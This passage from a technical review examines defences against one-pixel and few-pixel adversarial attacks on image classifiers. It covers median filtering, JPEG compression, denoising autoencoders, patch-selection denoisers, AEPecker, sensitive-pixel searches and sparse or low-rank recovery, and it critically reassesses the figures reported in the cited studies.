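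For the three networks with ordinary training, the filter raised accuracy under attack from 44.3% to 64.6% on AllConv, from 47.2% to 71.4% on NiN and from 28.8% to 65.2% on VGG16. These gains are best cases, because the group mentions that a defence sometimes made a correct label wrong after an attack had failed, but leaves those cases out of the results. The attack failed on 472 images for NiN. If the filter made the network mislabel 5% of them, accuracy under attack would be about 69% instead of 71.4%. The group didn't measure how the filter affects accuracy on unattacked images.

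Adding noise at prediction time rescued only 994 images, or 30%, and Arvidsson and colleagues conclude that it is not a workable defence. The altered pixel is typically more than 100 steps from its original value, so noise of about 13 steps leaves it close to where the attacker put it. The noise also disturbs all the other pixels. Across 3,072 values, it moves the image by about √3072 × 0.05 ≈ 2.8 in Euclidean distance, compared with at most 1.73 for a one-pixel attack. The noise can therefore make the image harder to recognise without undoing the attack.

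The group also reports that prediction-time noise worked best on networks trained with noise, except for AllConv. This holds for final accuracy under attack, mostly because the attack fooled those networks less often to begin with. The prediction-time noise corrected a smaller share of the fooled images on the noise-trained networks (27%) than on the ones with ordinary training (37%).

Changing the training had mixed effects. Training on noisy data cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 32% on NiN and from 65% to 53% on VGG16, with little or no loss of clean accuracy on the 1,000 images. On AllConv, it reduced clean accuracy from 80% to 50%. The attack then fooled the network on only 219 images, but that was 44% of the images it had classified correctly, about the same share as before. Ordinary augmentation worked better for AllConv, raising its clean accuracy to 84% and reducing the attack's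 success rate to 36%. With the median filter added, the attack fooled that network on 83 of the 1,000 images, the fewest for any combination.

Arvidsson and colleagues suggest that their attack's overall success rate was lower than the 68% Su and colleagues reported because their tests used the original CIFAR-10 images. Su and colleagues' own results on the original images, between 23% and 35%, are a closer comparison. Arvidsson and colleagues' attack succeeded 45% to 65% of the time on the three networks with ordinary training, so those networks may have been easier to fool than the ones Su and colleagues tested.

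Morshed and colleagues mix up some of these results in a later summary. They credit spatial smoothing with raising AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates the classes, to 0.982. In the original study, the AllConv network trained on augmented data reached that score without smoothing or attack. The 49% accuracy they list for Gaussian noise is the clean accuracy of the AllConv network trained on noisy images.

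### JPEG compression

JPEG compression might remove an altered pixel because it discards fine detail. The encoder divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then rounds the weight of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. A lower quality setting makes the rounding coarser.

Changing one pixel changes the weights of many patterns in its block. The transform preserves the sum of squared changes, so if the pixel changes by 128 steps, the 64 weights change by a root-mean-square of √(128²/64) = 16 steps. If a weight would otherwise be near zero, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 40 removes a change of 16, but rounding it to the nearest multiple of 4 preserves the change. Strong compression can therefore remove much of the change to the pixel, along with real detail of the same size.

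By the same calculation, a dense attack that moves every value by 8 steps changes the weights by a root-mean-square of only 8. The one-pixel attack has twice as large an effect on the block it hits, although it doesn't change the others. A quality setting that works against dense attacks may therefore be too weak against a one-pixel attack.

Most of the evidence for JPEG as a defence comes from dense attacks, especially FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), which changes every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. Cucu, Valenzise and colleagues (2023) studied quality settings from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10 images in *Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks Using JPEG Compression and One-Pixel Attack*. According to Morshed and colleagues, compression at quality 20 reduced the success rate of FGSM on VGG16 to 12.5%, but left visible artefacts.

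That figure isn't a result for one-pixel attacks, despite the study's title. Morshed and colleagues list a targeted one-pixel attack as part of the defence method, alongside JPEG, and give no success rate for one-pixel attacks on compressed images. They also convert the 12.5% into a defence success rate of 87.5%, but this isn't the share of fooled images that the defence recovered. If FGSM had originally fooled the network on half of the images, reducing that to 12.5% would mean recovering 75% of the fooled images.

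Results vary widely even for FGSM. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which compression at quality 10, a stronger setting, undid at most 30% of successful attacks that moved each value by 16 steps. That experiment did not measure how compression affected unattacked images.

### Denoising autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder learns how to clean an image instead of following a fixed rule. One part of the network, the encoder, compresses the image into a smaller set of numbers, and another, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. To train it, the defender corrupts clean images $x_i$ to produce noisy versions $\tilde{x}_i$, then typically adjusts the network $D$ to minimise

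$$\sum_i \left\| D(\tilde{x}_i) - x_i \right\|^2 .$$

Impulse noise, which replaces a few pixels with arbitrary values, is a natural choice of corruption for training an autoencoder to defend against few-pixel attacks. The defender can generate it without running thousands of queries to attack each training image. It only approximates an attack, because it changes pixels at random, while an attacker searches for the positions that most affect the classifier. An autoencoder's output also isn't limited the way a median filter's is, and because it recomputes every pixel, it can lose detail throughout the image.

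That loss can affect the classifier. *Siamese Denoising Autoencoders for Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Medical Image Analysis* (2025) proposes a design to address the drop in classification accuracy that denoising causes. The paper tests it against six attacks on X-rays, brain scans, and images of retinas and skin, but not against the one-pixel attack.

Tsai, Lee and colleagues tested an autoencoder against one-pixel attacks in *Adversarial Defense for Medical Images* (2025). They trained denoising models on images with impulse noise, then applied them to attacked images from four medical datasets covering skin, pathology, eye scans and chest images. They report that their new autoencoder performed well on all four, but caution that it may not withstand dense attacks, which they did not test.

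The abstract describes the measures of success only as standard image quality metrics, without naming them, and gives no figure for restored classification accuracy. A common metric of this kind is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a repaired image with the clean original:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images' pixel values. Higher scores mean a closer match.

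PSNR can be a poor guide to whether a defence has worked against a one-pixel attack. In a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, turning one black pixel white gives a PSNR of about 28.9 decibels. An autoencoder that removes the altered pixel but shifts every value by 10 grey levels scores 28.1, slightly worse than the attacked image, even if the classifier now gives the right label. One that only halves the change to the altered pixel and leaves the rest of the image intact scores about 35, even if the classifier is still wrong. Researchers have to run the classifier on the repaired images to find out how many diagnoses an autoencoder restores.

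## How do defences find and remove only the suspect pixels?

Some defences find suspect pixels without using the classifier, by estimating each pixel's colour from its surroundings or looking for extreme values. Others query the classifier to find the pixels that most affect its output. The first approach has produced much better results. The Patch Selection Denoiser compares each image with a denoised copy, and its designers report that it defended against 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. The best method that queries the classifier included the altered pixel among its five suspects for at most 30.1% of attacked images. Morshed and colleagues list selective pixel recovery among the priorities for future research.

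### The Patch Selection Denoiser

Chen, Xu and Han designed the Patch Selection Denoiser in 2019 to repair a few small patches of an image and leave the rest exactly as it was. It relies on a trained denoiser and has five steps:

1. Take a few images and add random impulse noise to them over and over, to produce a very large number of noisy images.
2. Train a deep residual network on pairs of these, with one noisy image as the input and another as the target.
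3. Run the trained network on the image that needs a label, to get a denoised copy.
4. Move a window over the image and its copy together, and count the pixels in each window that differ by more than a set amount.
5. If the count exceeds a second threshold, replace that patch of the image with the same patch from the denoised copy.

The defender performs the first two steps once and the other three for every image. A residual network suits the task because its layers compute corrections to their input instead of a whole new output, and most pixels need no correction. The defence doesn't use the classifier, so the same denoiser could in principle protect any classifier that handles similar images.

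### Why noisy targets work

Training a denoiser usually requires a clean target for each noisy input. Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Noise2Noise* that a second noisy copy of the same picture can serve as the target. The network can't predict the random noise in the second copy from the first, so the best it can do is predict the picture they share.

Write the clean image as $x$ and the two copies as $y_1 = x + e_1$ and $y_2 = x + e_2$. The squared error of a denoiser $f$ against the noisy target is then, on average,

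$$\mathbb{E}\|f(y_1)-y_2\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|f(y_1)-x\|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\langle f(y_1)-x,\; e_2\rangle + \mathbb{E}\|e_2\|^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every denoiser. The middle term is zero if the noise in the second copy averages zero at every pixel and doesn't depend on the first copy. The remaining term is the error against the clean image, so the denoiser that best predicts the noisy target also best predicts the clean image.

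This result assumes unlimited data. *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) notes that denoisers perform slightly worse with a finite number of pairs, and that photographing the same scene twice in exact alignment is often impractical. A defender who adds the noise artificially doesn't need to take a second photograph. In tests by Lehtinen and colleagues with Gaussian noise, a network trained on clean targets scored a PSNR of 31.63 decibels and one trained on noisy targets scored 31.61.

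Impulse noise doesn't average zero, because a random colour is usually darker than a bright pixel and brighter than a dark one. The defender's choice of error measure therefore affects what the network learns. Suppose a pixel's true value is 200, and its values in five noisy targets are 200, 200, 200, 200 and 30. The single prediction that minimises total squared error is the mean, 166, whereas the median, 200, minimises total absolute error.

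More generally, suppose the noise replaces a value $v$ with probability $p$, choosing the new value evenly between 0 and 255. Squared error then pulls the prediction towards

$$(1-p)\,v + 127.5\,p,$$

which for $v = 200$ is about 193 when the noise hits 10% of pixels and 164 when it hits 50%. The whole picture drifts towards grey. With absolute error, the prediction stays at 200 as long as the noise hits fewer than half of the pixels, because more than half of the targets then still have the true value. Beyond that point, very bright and very dark pixels are the first to drift. If the noise hits 70% of pixels, about 55% of the targets for this pixel are below 200, and the median drops to 182. A mid-grey pixel keeps its value.

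Lehtinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. For heavier noise, they trained the network to predict the mode, the most common value, because the true colour remains the most common even when noise has replaced 90% of the pixels. Their error measure was $(|f(\hat{x})-\hat{y}|+10^{-8})^{\gamma}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the noisy input and $\hat{y}$ the noisy target, and they gradually lowered $\gamma$ from 2 to 0 during training. A defence against few-pixel attacks hardly needs this, because if the training noise affects 1% of pixels, even squared error shifts a pure white pixel by only about 1.3 steps.

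More importantly here, squared error trains the network to output the average when several clean images could have produced the same input. If an attacker alters a pixel on the boundary between a dark object and a bright sky, the denoiser may be unable to determine which side the pixel belonged to, in which case it will fill in a brightness between the two.

Training without clean data is less of an advantage than Chen, Xu and Han suggest, because they add the noise themselves and could use the original images as targets. Noisy targets also don't remove flaws that were in the originals, because both noisy copies contain those flaws and the network learns to keep whatever the copies share. Noisy targets may still help slightly. When Lehtinen and colleagues deleted random pixels instead of recolouring them, noisy targets scored 32.02 decibels and clean ones 31.85, possibly because the noisy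 targets discouraged overfitting.

Training on only a few images may also limit the denoiser. Lehtinen and colleagues compared three ways of using 2,000 noisy photographs for training. The first used one noisy and one clean version of each of 100 scenes, with each clean version made by averaging 19 noisy photographs. Using every possible noisy pair from the same scenes instead improved the results by several tenths of a decibel. Using two noisy photographs of each of 1,000 scenes improved them again by a similar amount. More noise patterns on the same few pictures therefore help, but the denoiser still benefits from a wider range of pictures.

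### Setting the two thresholds

The denoiser's output differs at least slightly from the input almost everywhere, so the two thresholds determine how much of the image the defence replaces. Here is a 4×4 piece of a grey image, with its denoised copy and the absolute differences between them:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 52 & 54 & 55 & 53\\ 51 & 240 & 56 & 54\\ 50 & 53 & 57 & 130\\ 52 & 55 & 54 & 56 \end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 53 & 54 & 54 & 54\\ 52 & 56 & 55 & 55\\ 51 & 54 & 56 & 92\\ 52 & 54 & 55 & 57 \end{pmatrix} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 184 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 38\\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

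An attacker has set one pixel to 240. Another pixel, with a value of 130, is a genuine detail, such as a small light. The denoiser assigns about equal probability to this second pixel being real or noise, so it outputs a value halfway between 130 and the surrounding values. If the window covers 2×2 pixels and moves two pixels at a time, it divides this piece of the image into four patches.

| Difference must exceed | Number of such pixels must exceed | Patches replaced | Effect |
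|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | top left | altered pixel falls to 56, light stays at 130 |
| 20 | 0 | top left, bottom right | altered pixel falls to 56, light dims to 92 |
| 0 | 0 | all four | same as denoising the whole image |
| 100 | 1 | none | altered pixel stays at 240 |

The first setting works best here. It also changes the three clean pixels around the altered one, but by no more than one step each. A 3×3 median filter would have erased the light along with the altered pixel.

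As the last row shows, a single altered pixel produces only one large difference, so a defence whose second threshold requires more than one per patch will miss it unless the denoiser also changes some of its neighbours substantially. Raising this threshold would preserve isolated details such as the light, but also isolated altered pixels. The abstract by Chen, Xu and Han doesn't give the threshold values or window size.

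Attacks that fall below the first threshold also go undetected. A threshold of 20 steps would miss many of the pixels in Su and colleagues' subtler five-pixel attack, which change by an average of about 19 steps per channel, and a threshold of 100 would miss nearly all of them.

Chen, Xu and Han report almost no side effects on clean images, though again the abstract gives no number. This is plausible because the classifier receives the original image unchanged if no patch crosses the thresholds, whereas a median filter or an autoencoder applied to the whole image alters clean images too. A false alarm replaces only one small patch, about 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 image if patches are 2×2.

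### AEPecker's repair

AEPecker, by Zuo and colleagues, finds suspect pixels with a fixed rule instead of a trained denoiser. It scales the image's values to between 0 and 1, then checks each colour channel separately and marks any value below a dark threshold α or above a bright threshold β. In an example from the paper, an attack changes a pixel's red, green and blue values from (0.32, 0.56, 0.62) to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96). With β at 0.8, the rule marks only the blue value, so the repair leaves the red and green values unchanged.

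Two exceptions protect genuine bright and dark areas. The rule ignores a bright value if the pixel's other two channels are also above 0.7. It also unmarks groups of adjoining marked pixels above a size limit, for which the recommended value is between three and ten pixels, because altered pixels are usually scattered. A standard inpainting algorithm, originally for restoring damaged pictures, then fills in the remaining marked values from the surrounding pixels.

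The thresholds strongly affect the results. Zuo and colleagues tested nine threshold combinations on 1,000 successful CW-L0 attacks and 1,000 successful JSMA attacks on CIFAR-10. The two attacks targeted different networks, so the two columns don't directly compare them.

| Repair | CW-L0 images corrected | JSMA images corrected |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 0.7 | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| α = 0.0, β = 0.8 | 76.0% | 96.1% |
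| α = 0.1, β = 0.8 | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.6 | 84.2% | 63.2% |
| Median filter | 79.8% | 85.3% |

The group's headline figures of 87.3% and 96.1% come from different rows, because it chose the best row for each attack using the same images it reports results on. A defender has to set the thresholds without knowing which attack is coming, so the third row, at 86.2% and 91.2%, is a fairer estimate. It is still about six percentage points better than the median filter against either attack.

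The JSMA result probably reflects how the group ran that attack. Their settings make JSMA raise values to the maximum, so looking for dark pixels doesn't help the defender and removes some genuine shadows. With α at 0, however, the rule never marks a dark value, so the repair would miss a pixel that an attacker paints pure black, as it misses a pure white one at any setting.

Repairing every image also causes the classifier to mislabel some clean ones. Of 1,000 unattacked CIFAR-10 images that the ResNet had labelled correctly, it still labelled 95.6% correctly after the repair. On MNIST the figure was 99.7%. The group doesn't say which thresholds it used for this test. Wider thresholds mark more genuine pixels as suspect, so the loss of accuracy probably depends on them too.

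### AEPecker's detector

To avoid repairing every image, AEPecker first decides whether an image has been attacked. It passes the image and its inpainted copy through a Siamese network, which consists of two identical small networks with the same weights. Each produces a short list of numbers, and the distance $D$ between the two lists measures how different the pair is. Training minimises

$$(1-Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 + Y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,m-D)^2,$$

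where $Y$ is 0 for a clean image and 1 for an attacked one. The first part pulls the two lists together when the image is clean. The second pushes them at least a margin $m$ apart when it isn't. If the margin is 1, an attacked pair at a distance of 0.4 adds 0.18 to the total, and one at a distance of 1.2 adds nothing.

The training set for each attack held 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the JSMA detector caught 99.7% of attacked images with no false alarms among 1,000 clean ones, and the CW-L0 detector caught 97.1% with 5.5% false alarms. A single detector trained on both attacks had 2.0% false alarms. The classifier receives the repaired image only when the detector raises an alarm, so with this detector the repair can reduce clean accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

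Once trained, the detector needs no access to the classifier and takes about half a millisecond per image. It can also detect an attack it was not trained on. A detector trained only on JSMA images made to fool one network caught 99.4% of CW-L0 images made to fool another, compared with 97.1% for the detector trained on CW-L0 itself. The group gives no false-alarm rate for the transferred detector, so part of the improvement may come from flagging more images overall, including clean ones.

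The detector's success may not depend much on inpainting. When Zuo and colleagues replaced the inpainted copy with one that had fewer colour levels, the detector still caught 99.6% of JSMA images and 99.4% of CW-L0 images, with 2.1% false alarms. Reducing the colour levels repaired far fewer images, restoring the right label for at most 27% of the JSMA images and 57% of the CW-L0 images. The group credits the Siamese design for the detection, but the network may simply have learned to recognise the extreme, scattered pixels that these attacks leave, in which case it might do worse against subtler changes. Testing a detector given only the attacked image would have helped to separate these explanations.

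### Searching through the classifier

Other methods look for the altered pixel by studying how the classifier responds to changes. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested two of these methods in *Detection Mechanisms of One-Pixel Attack*. They used 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a one-pixel attack had made a VGG-16 network label all of them as airplanes.

The first method, trigger detection, needs full access to the network, including its gradients. For each possible label, it looks for the smallest pixel change that would make the network assign that label to all images from other classes. If one label needs a much smaller change than the rest, the method treats that label as the attacker's target and the pixel as the altered one. It found the right pixel in 9.1% of the images. The idea comes from work on backdoors, where an attacker trains a model to react to the same mark on any picture. It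 is poorly suited to one-pixel attacks because the attacker chooses the pixel and colour for one image, and they need not work on others.

The second method, candidate detection, needs only the class probabilities. It runs the attack's differential evolution search on the attacked image, for each label in turn, and returns the five pixels whose changes have the greatest effect. Wang and colleagues count this as a success if the altered pixel is one of the five. They report a success rate of 30.1%, the best of five runs that averaged 24.7% and went as low as 20.4%. Returning ten pixels instead of five didn't improve the rate, and returning only one reduced it to 5.4%.

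Both methods do far better than guessing, since five random pixels would include the altered one only 0.5% of the time. They are still much too weak to serve as a defence alone, because on average only about one in 20 of the pixels that candidate detection returns is the altered one. Neither method has a false-alarm rate for clean images, because the group assumed that every image had been attacked and left separating clean images from attacked ones to future work.

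The attacked pixel is hard to find partly because the attacker uses whichever vulnerable pixel their search happens to find. An attacked image may also lie so close to the boundary between two classes that changing any of several pixels would change its label again. The defender's search can then select a pixel that the attacker never changed.

Vulnerable pixels also tend to be next to each other. *AESOP* (2023), which tried every possible one-pixel change to 10,000 MNIST digits, found that checking only every second pixel in each direction would still reveal 94.53% of the attacks. A search for the altered pixel may therefore often pick a pixel next to it. Wang and colleagues count these near misses as failures, but a defence that replaced a small patch around each candidate would still remove the altered pixel. They didn't measure how often near misses happen, so their 30.1% success rate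 may understate how useful their candidates would be to such a defence.

Attack positions could also help narrow the search. In *AESOP*, only 3.9% of attacks were on the outer two rings of pixels, which make up about a quarter of an MNIST image. MNIST digits are in the middle of the image, so the pattern may be weaker in photographs.

OPA2D, a related framework from Nguyen-Son and colleagues in 2021, generates, detects and defends against one-pixel attacks. According to *AESOP*, it identifies vulnerable pixels from differences in the classifier's confidence scores, which suggests that it needs only the classifier's outputs. *AESOP* doesn't report OPA2D's detection rate or false-alarm rate.

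### Repairing the most sensitive pixels

In *Progressive Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning as a Service*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) combine this kind of search with pixel repair. They use differential evolution to find a chosen number of sensitive pixels, whose values strongly affect the classifier's output, and replace each one with the average of its eight neighbours, or fewer at the edge of the image. Like candidate detection, the method needs only the classifier's class probabilities.

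The group mentions the one-pixel attack as a motivation but tested the defence on three attacks that change pixels all over the image: FGSM and two stronger methods, BIM and PGD, which repeat it in smaller steps. These are the shares of successfully attacked CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet labelled correctly after the repair:

| Pixels replaced | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.43% | 0.26% | 0.23% |
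| 10 | 52.23% | 2.18% | 1.69% |
| 50 | 70.11% | 17.18% | 14.45% |
| 100 | 84.26% | 32.25% | 21.33% |

Replacing 100 pixels affects about a tenth of the image, so the attack remains in the other nine-tenths. The 84.26% for FGSM must therefore mean that many of those wrong labels were easy to disturb. The table is of little use for judging repairs to one-pixel attacks. Replacing the right pixel might work very well against them, but the attacks in the table have no single right pixel to find.

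The defence has no step for deciding whether an image has been attacked, so it has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. It searches every image for sensitive pixels and smooths any it finds. In a clean image, those pixels may be details the classifier needs, yet the group reports no results for clean images. The search is also slow, because labelling one image can take as many queries as a full run of the original attack. The group claims to halve computation compared with defences that need extra training.

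### Detecting attacks with autoencoders

An autoencoder can flag an attacked image without using the classifier. The defender trains it only on clean images, so it learns to reconstruct them well. It is likely to reconstruct an altered pixel badly, because nothing in its training resembled that pixel. The defender therefore looks for large differences between the image and its reconstruction.

*Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders* (Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen, 2022) applies this idea to pathology images. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a range of likely values for each number in its summary of the image, and the decoder rebuilds the image from values drawn at random from those ranges. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and ranges that stray too far from a standard bell curve. This makes it harder for the network to store an odd detail such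 as a single bright pixel.

The largest single difference between a pixel and its rebuilt value is a much better signal of an attack than the average difference. In a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, an altered pixel that is 128 steps from its rebuilt value adds only about 0.03 steps to the average. An autoencoder that is off by a few steps everywhere would hide that completely. However, a sharp speck of real tissue can also produce a large difference.

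*Practical Attack and Defense Methods for Integrity of Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis on pathology systems, found that ordinary convolutional autoencoders can detect changes to just a few pixels but generalise poorly. A hospital may have to retrain the detector if a new scanner or new software significantly changes the quality or colours of its images. AEPecker's repair rule needs no training, though its thresholds might need adjusting for a new scanner.

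## How do reconstruction defences rebuild the image?

Reconstruction defences use the rest of the image to estimate what colour a pixel should have been. Some compare each pixel with its neighbours, some assume that a clean image has a simple overall structure, and some train a network to fill in missing pixels. Vargas, Liao and Kanzaki (2020), in *Perceptual Deep Neural Networks*, replaced every pixel with a network's prediction of it. On CIFAR-10, their ten-pixel attack succeeded 4.4% of the time against this system, compared with 96.2% against an ordinary ResNet. Methods that assume a simple structure have a clearer mathematical basis, but less detail has been published on how well they work against one-pixel attacks.

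### Comparing a pixel with its neighbours

Liu and colleagues based their 2020 defence on the observation that an N-pixel attack leaves pixels that differ obviously from their neighbours. Their algorithm has three stages, and Morshed and colleagues list its processing steps as difference maps, average maps and reconstruction. The abstract gives no formulas, but judging by the names, the difference map probably records how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, and the average map holds the mean colour of those neighbours. The last stage would then replace each pixel that differs greatly from its neighbours with their average.

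Suppose an attacker turns one pixel white (255) in a flat grey area where every value is 54. The pixel's eight neighbours average 54, so it differs from their average by 201. Each of those neighbours has the white pixel among its own eight neighbours, which average (7 × 54 + 255)/8 ≈ 79, so it differs from their average by only 25. A defence with a threshold of 100 would pick out only the altered pixel and return it to 54.

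The same threshold would preserve most edges. Where a bright area with pixel values of 200 meets a dark area of 50 along a straight line, a bright pixel on the boundary differs from its neighbours' average by 56, so the defence would keep it. The corner pixel of a bright square differs by 94, so the defence would keep that too, whereas a 3×3 median filter would remove it. A light that fills only one pixel differs by 150, and the defence would erase it.

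Altered pixels that touch each other make the averages less accurate. If two white pixels sit side by side in the grey area, the defence replaces both with 79, which is 25 steps too bright. Altered pixels rarely touch when they are scattered. If an attacker changes 15 random pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, only about one in ten of them touches another. That may help explain why Liu and colleagues report similar defence rates, between 90% and 92%, for every N they tested from 1 to 15.

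After reconstruction, the classifier correctly labelled 92% of the unattacked CIFAR-10 test set. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defence maintains the original accuracy, but their abstract doesn't give that figure. Undefended CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of 93.0% in Vargas and colleagues' study and 94.84% in Xu and colleagues' study. If Liu and colleagues' network was similar, reconstruction lowered its accuracy by between one and three percentage points.

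### Splitting the image into a simple part and a sparse part

A second approach uses the whole image at once. *Do not get fooled* (Husnoo and Anwar, 2021) proposed a defence for internet-connected devices such as industrial sensors. According to Morshed and colleagues, it recovers the image with the accelerated proximal gradient algorithm. In image recovery, this algorithm is commonly used for robust principal component analysis, which separates an image into a simple part and a few isolated changes.

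Treat a grey image as a matrix $X$ of pixel values. Its rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. If every row is a brighter or darker copy of the same row, the rank is 1. Smooth or repetitive pictures are close to having a low rank, while an attack on a few pixels adds a matrix that is zero almost everywhere. The defender therefore looks for a low-rank part $L$ and a sparse part $S$ that solve

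$$\text{minimise } \|L\|_* + \lambda \|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = L + S,$$

and passes $L$ to the classifier. The nuclear norm $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly each independent pattern contributes. The L1 norm $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. These norms replace the rank and the number of changed pixels, which are much harder to minimise directly. The defender doesn't need to know which pixel is suspect, because the split finds the altered pixel and estimates its original value in the same calculation.

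The algorithm relaxes the requirement that $L$ and $S$ add up exactly to $X$. It instead minimises

$$\mu\|L\|_* + \mu\lambda\|S\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|X - L - S\|_F^2,$$

where the last term is half the sum of squared errors and a smaller $\mu$ makes those errors matter more. One iteration has four steps:

1. Move $L$ and $S$ a little further in the direction of their last change. This is the acceleration.
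2. Calculate the remainder, $X - L - S$, and add half of it to each part.
3. Subtract $\mu/2$ from every singular value of $L$, setting any that would become negative to zero.
4. Move every entry of $S$ towards zero by $\lambda\mu/2$, setting any smaller entries to zero.

If the amount in step 3 is 20, singular values of 300, 40 and 5 become 280, 20 and 0. The faintest pattern disappears from $L$, and the next iteration again divides what is left over between $L$ and $S$. Step 4 shrinks individual pixel values in the same way, so only large isolated values stay in $S$.

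The weight λ sets the penalty for treating part of the image as an isolated change. If λ is 1 or more, the defence removes nothing, because a lone altered pixel adds no more to the total penalty in $L$ than in $S$. If λ is 1/32 or less, a 32 by 32 image with no black pixels moves entirely into $S$, and the classifier receives a blank image. On a flat grey image with one brighter pixel, any value between those limits separates the pixel exactly. The choice of λ matters more for real images, and a common default is one divided by the square root of the image's longer side, about 0.18 for CIFAR-10.

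This method treats some genuine details as attacks. In a black 32 by 32 image, a horizontal white line one pixel wide that crosses the whole image has rank 1, and its nuclear norm is √32 ≈ 5.7 times its brightness. At λ = 0.5, putting the line in $S$ would add 16 times its brightness to the objective, so it stays in $L$. A diagonal line has 32 independent rows and would add 32 times its brightness in $L$ but only 16 times in $S$, so the method moves it to $S$ and erases it. The method also erases a diagonal line two pixels wide. This could matter for MNIST, where digits consist of thin strokes in all directions.

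Morshed and colleagues report that Husnoo and Anwar tested their defence with LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and got a restored accuracy of 98.7%, with 0.5 as the best value of λ. Husnoo and Anwar may have used the formula above, which also contains λ, but the symbol could mean something else in their work.

The 98.7% is also hard to interpret because Morshed and colleagues don't separate the two datasets. LeNet's accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images is normally far below 98.7%, so the figure can't be its overall accuracy there. It may be the accuracy on MNIST or the share of fooled images that the defence corrected. Morshed and colleagues add that the defender has to tune λ by hand and that the recovery step isn't integrated into the network. If Husnoo and Anwar chose λ using the same images they report on, the result is a best case.

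*Get your Foes Fooled* (Khowaja, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a related method for a different purpose: it is meant to stop an eavesdropper from rebuilding medical images. The owner of the images, such as a clinic, applies a few-pixel attack, JSMA, to them before sending features computed from them to a server, which a laboratory might operate. The server then uses a proximal gradient method to undo the damage.

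Their results are little evidence of how well the defence would work against a real attacker, because the network's input includes the same map that guided the attack, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the label. The formula they call robust principal component analysis also differs from the usual one, because they print the nuclear norm for both parts and subtract the second. The nuclear norm doesn't favour scattered changes in the way the L1 norm does, so this may be a misprint.

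### Recovery with a guarantee

The defence in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) treats an image as a mixture of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does. A few patterns often carry most of the picture, whereas a single altered pixel adds a little to every pattern. The algorithm estimates the main patterns even when an attacker has changed a limited number of pixels by any amount.

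A row of eight pixels shows how such a recovery can work. Suppose all eight originally had the value 50, which takes only one pattern, the constant one. An attacker changes one of them to 90:

1. The strongest pattern is still the constant one, with a value of 55, the average of the row.
2. The altered pixel is furthest from that estimate, by 35 steps, so the defender treats those 35 steps as the attack and subtracts them.
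3. The row now holds seven pixels at 50 and one at 55, and its average is 50.6.
4. Repeating the process from the original row with this better estimate gives 50.08, and each further round divides the error by eight.

Whether the image can be recovered depends on a mathematical fact about Fourier patterns, the waves that add up to form a picture. If a picture of $n$ pixels isn't entirely zero, the number of its nonzero pixels multiplied by the number of its nonzero Fourier patterns is at least $n$, so the two numbers can't both be small.

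Now suppose that two different clean images, each made of at most $k$ patterns, could both have produced the same attacked image through changes to at most $N$ pixels. The difference between them would have at most $2k$ patterns and $2N$ nonzero pixels, so $4kN$ would have to be at least $n$. If

$$4kN < n,$$

only one clean image is possible, and a defender can in principle recover it exactly.

For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, $n$ is 1,024, so the condition allows up to 255 patterns when the attacker changes one pixel, 51 for five pixels and 17 for fifteen. Staying within these limits guarantees recovery, but recovery can also succeed beyond them, because only an unlucky combination of image and changed pixels would create real ambiguity.

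Natural images don't strictly satisfy the condition, because nearly all their patterns have some weight. A guarantee for approximately sparse images must therefore allow for an error that grows with the weight of the patterns left out. Fine texture, such as fur or gravel, spreads weight over many patterns. A genuine one-pixel detail is the worst case, since it adds equally to all 1,024 patterns and has the same form as a one-pixel attack. A defender who keeps only 17 patterns would also give the classifier a very blurred image, even without an attack.

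Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas tested the defence against JSMA and CW-L0 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small grey pictures of clothing. Those images are simpler than colour photographs, and both attacks usually change more than one pixel. Dhaliwal and Hambrook's later *Compressive Recovery Defense* extends the approach with recovery guarantees for attacks that limit Euclidean distance or the largest change to any value. Both defences guarantee how closely the rebuilt image matches the original, but the classifier must still be able to recognise the simplified picture.

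### Predicting every pixel from its surroundings

Instead of relying on the assumption that photographs are low-rank or sparse, a defence can use a network that learns what they look like. Vargas and colleagues were inspired by how the brain fills in the eye's blind spot from its surroundings. Their classifier receives only a recreated version of the image, never the original.

Their inpainting version hides every pixel once. It uses ten masks, each covering a different 10% of the image, and an autoencoder fills in the hidden parts of each masked copy. The defender then keeps only the filled-in pixels from each copy and joins them into a new image:

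$$\varphi(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{9} M_k \odot F\bigl((1-M_k)\odot x\bigr),$$

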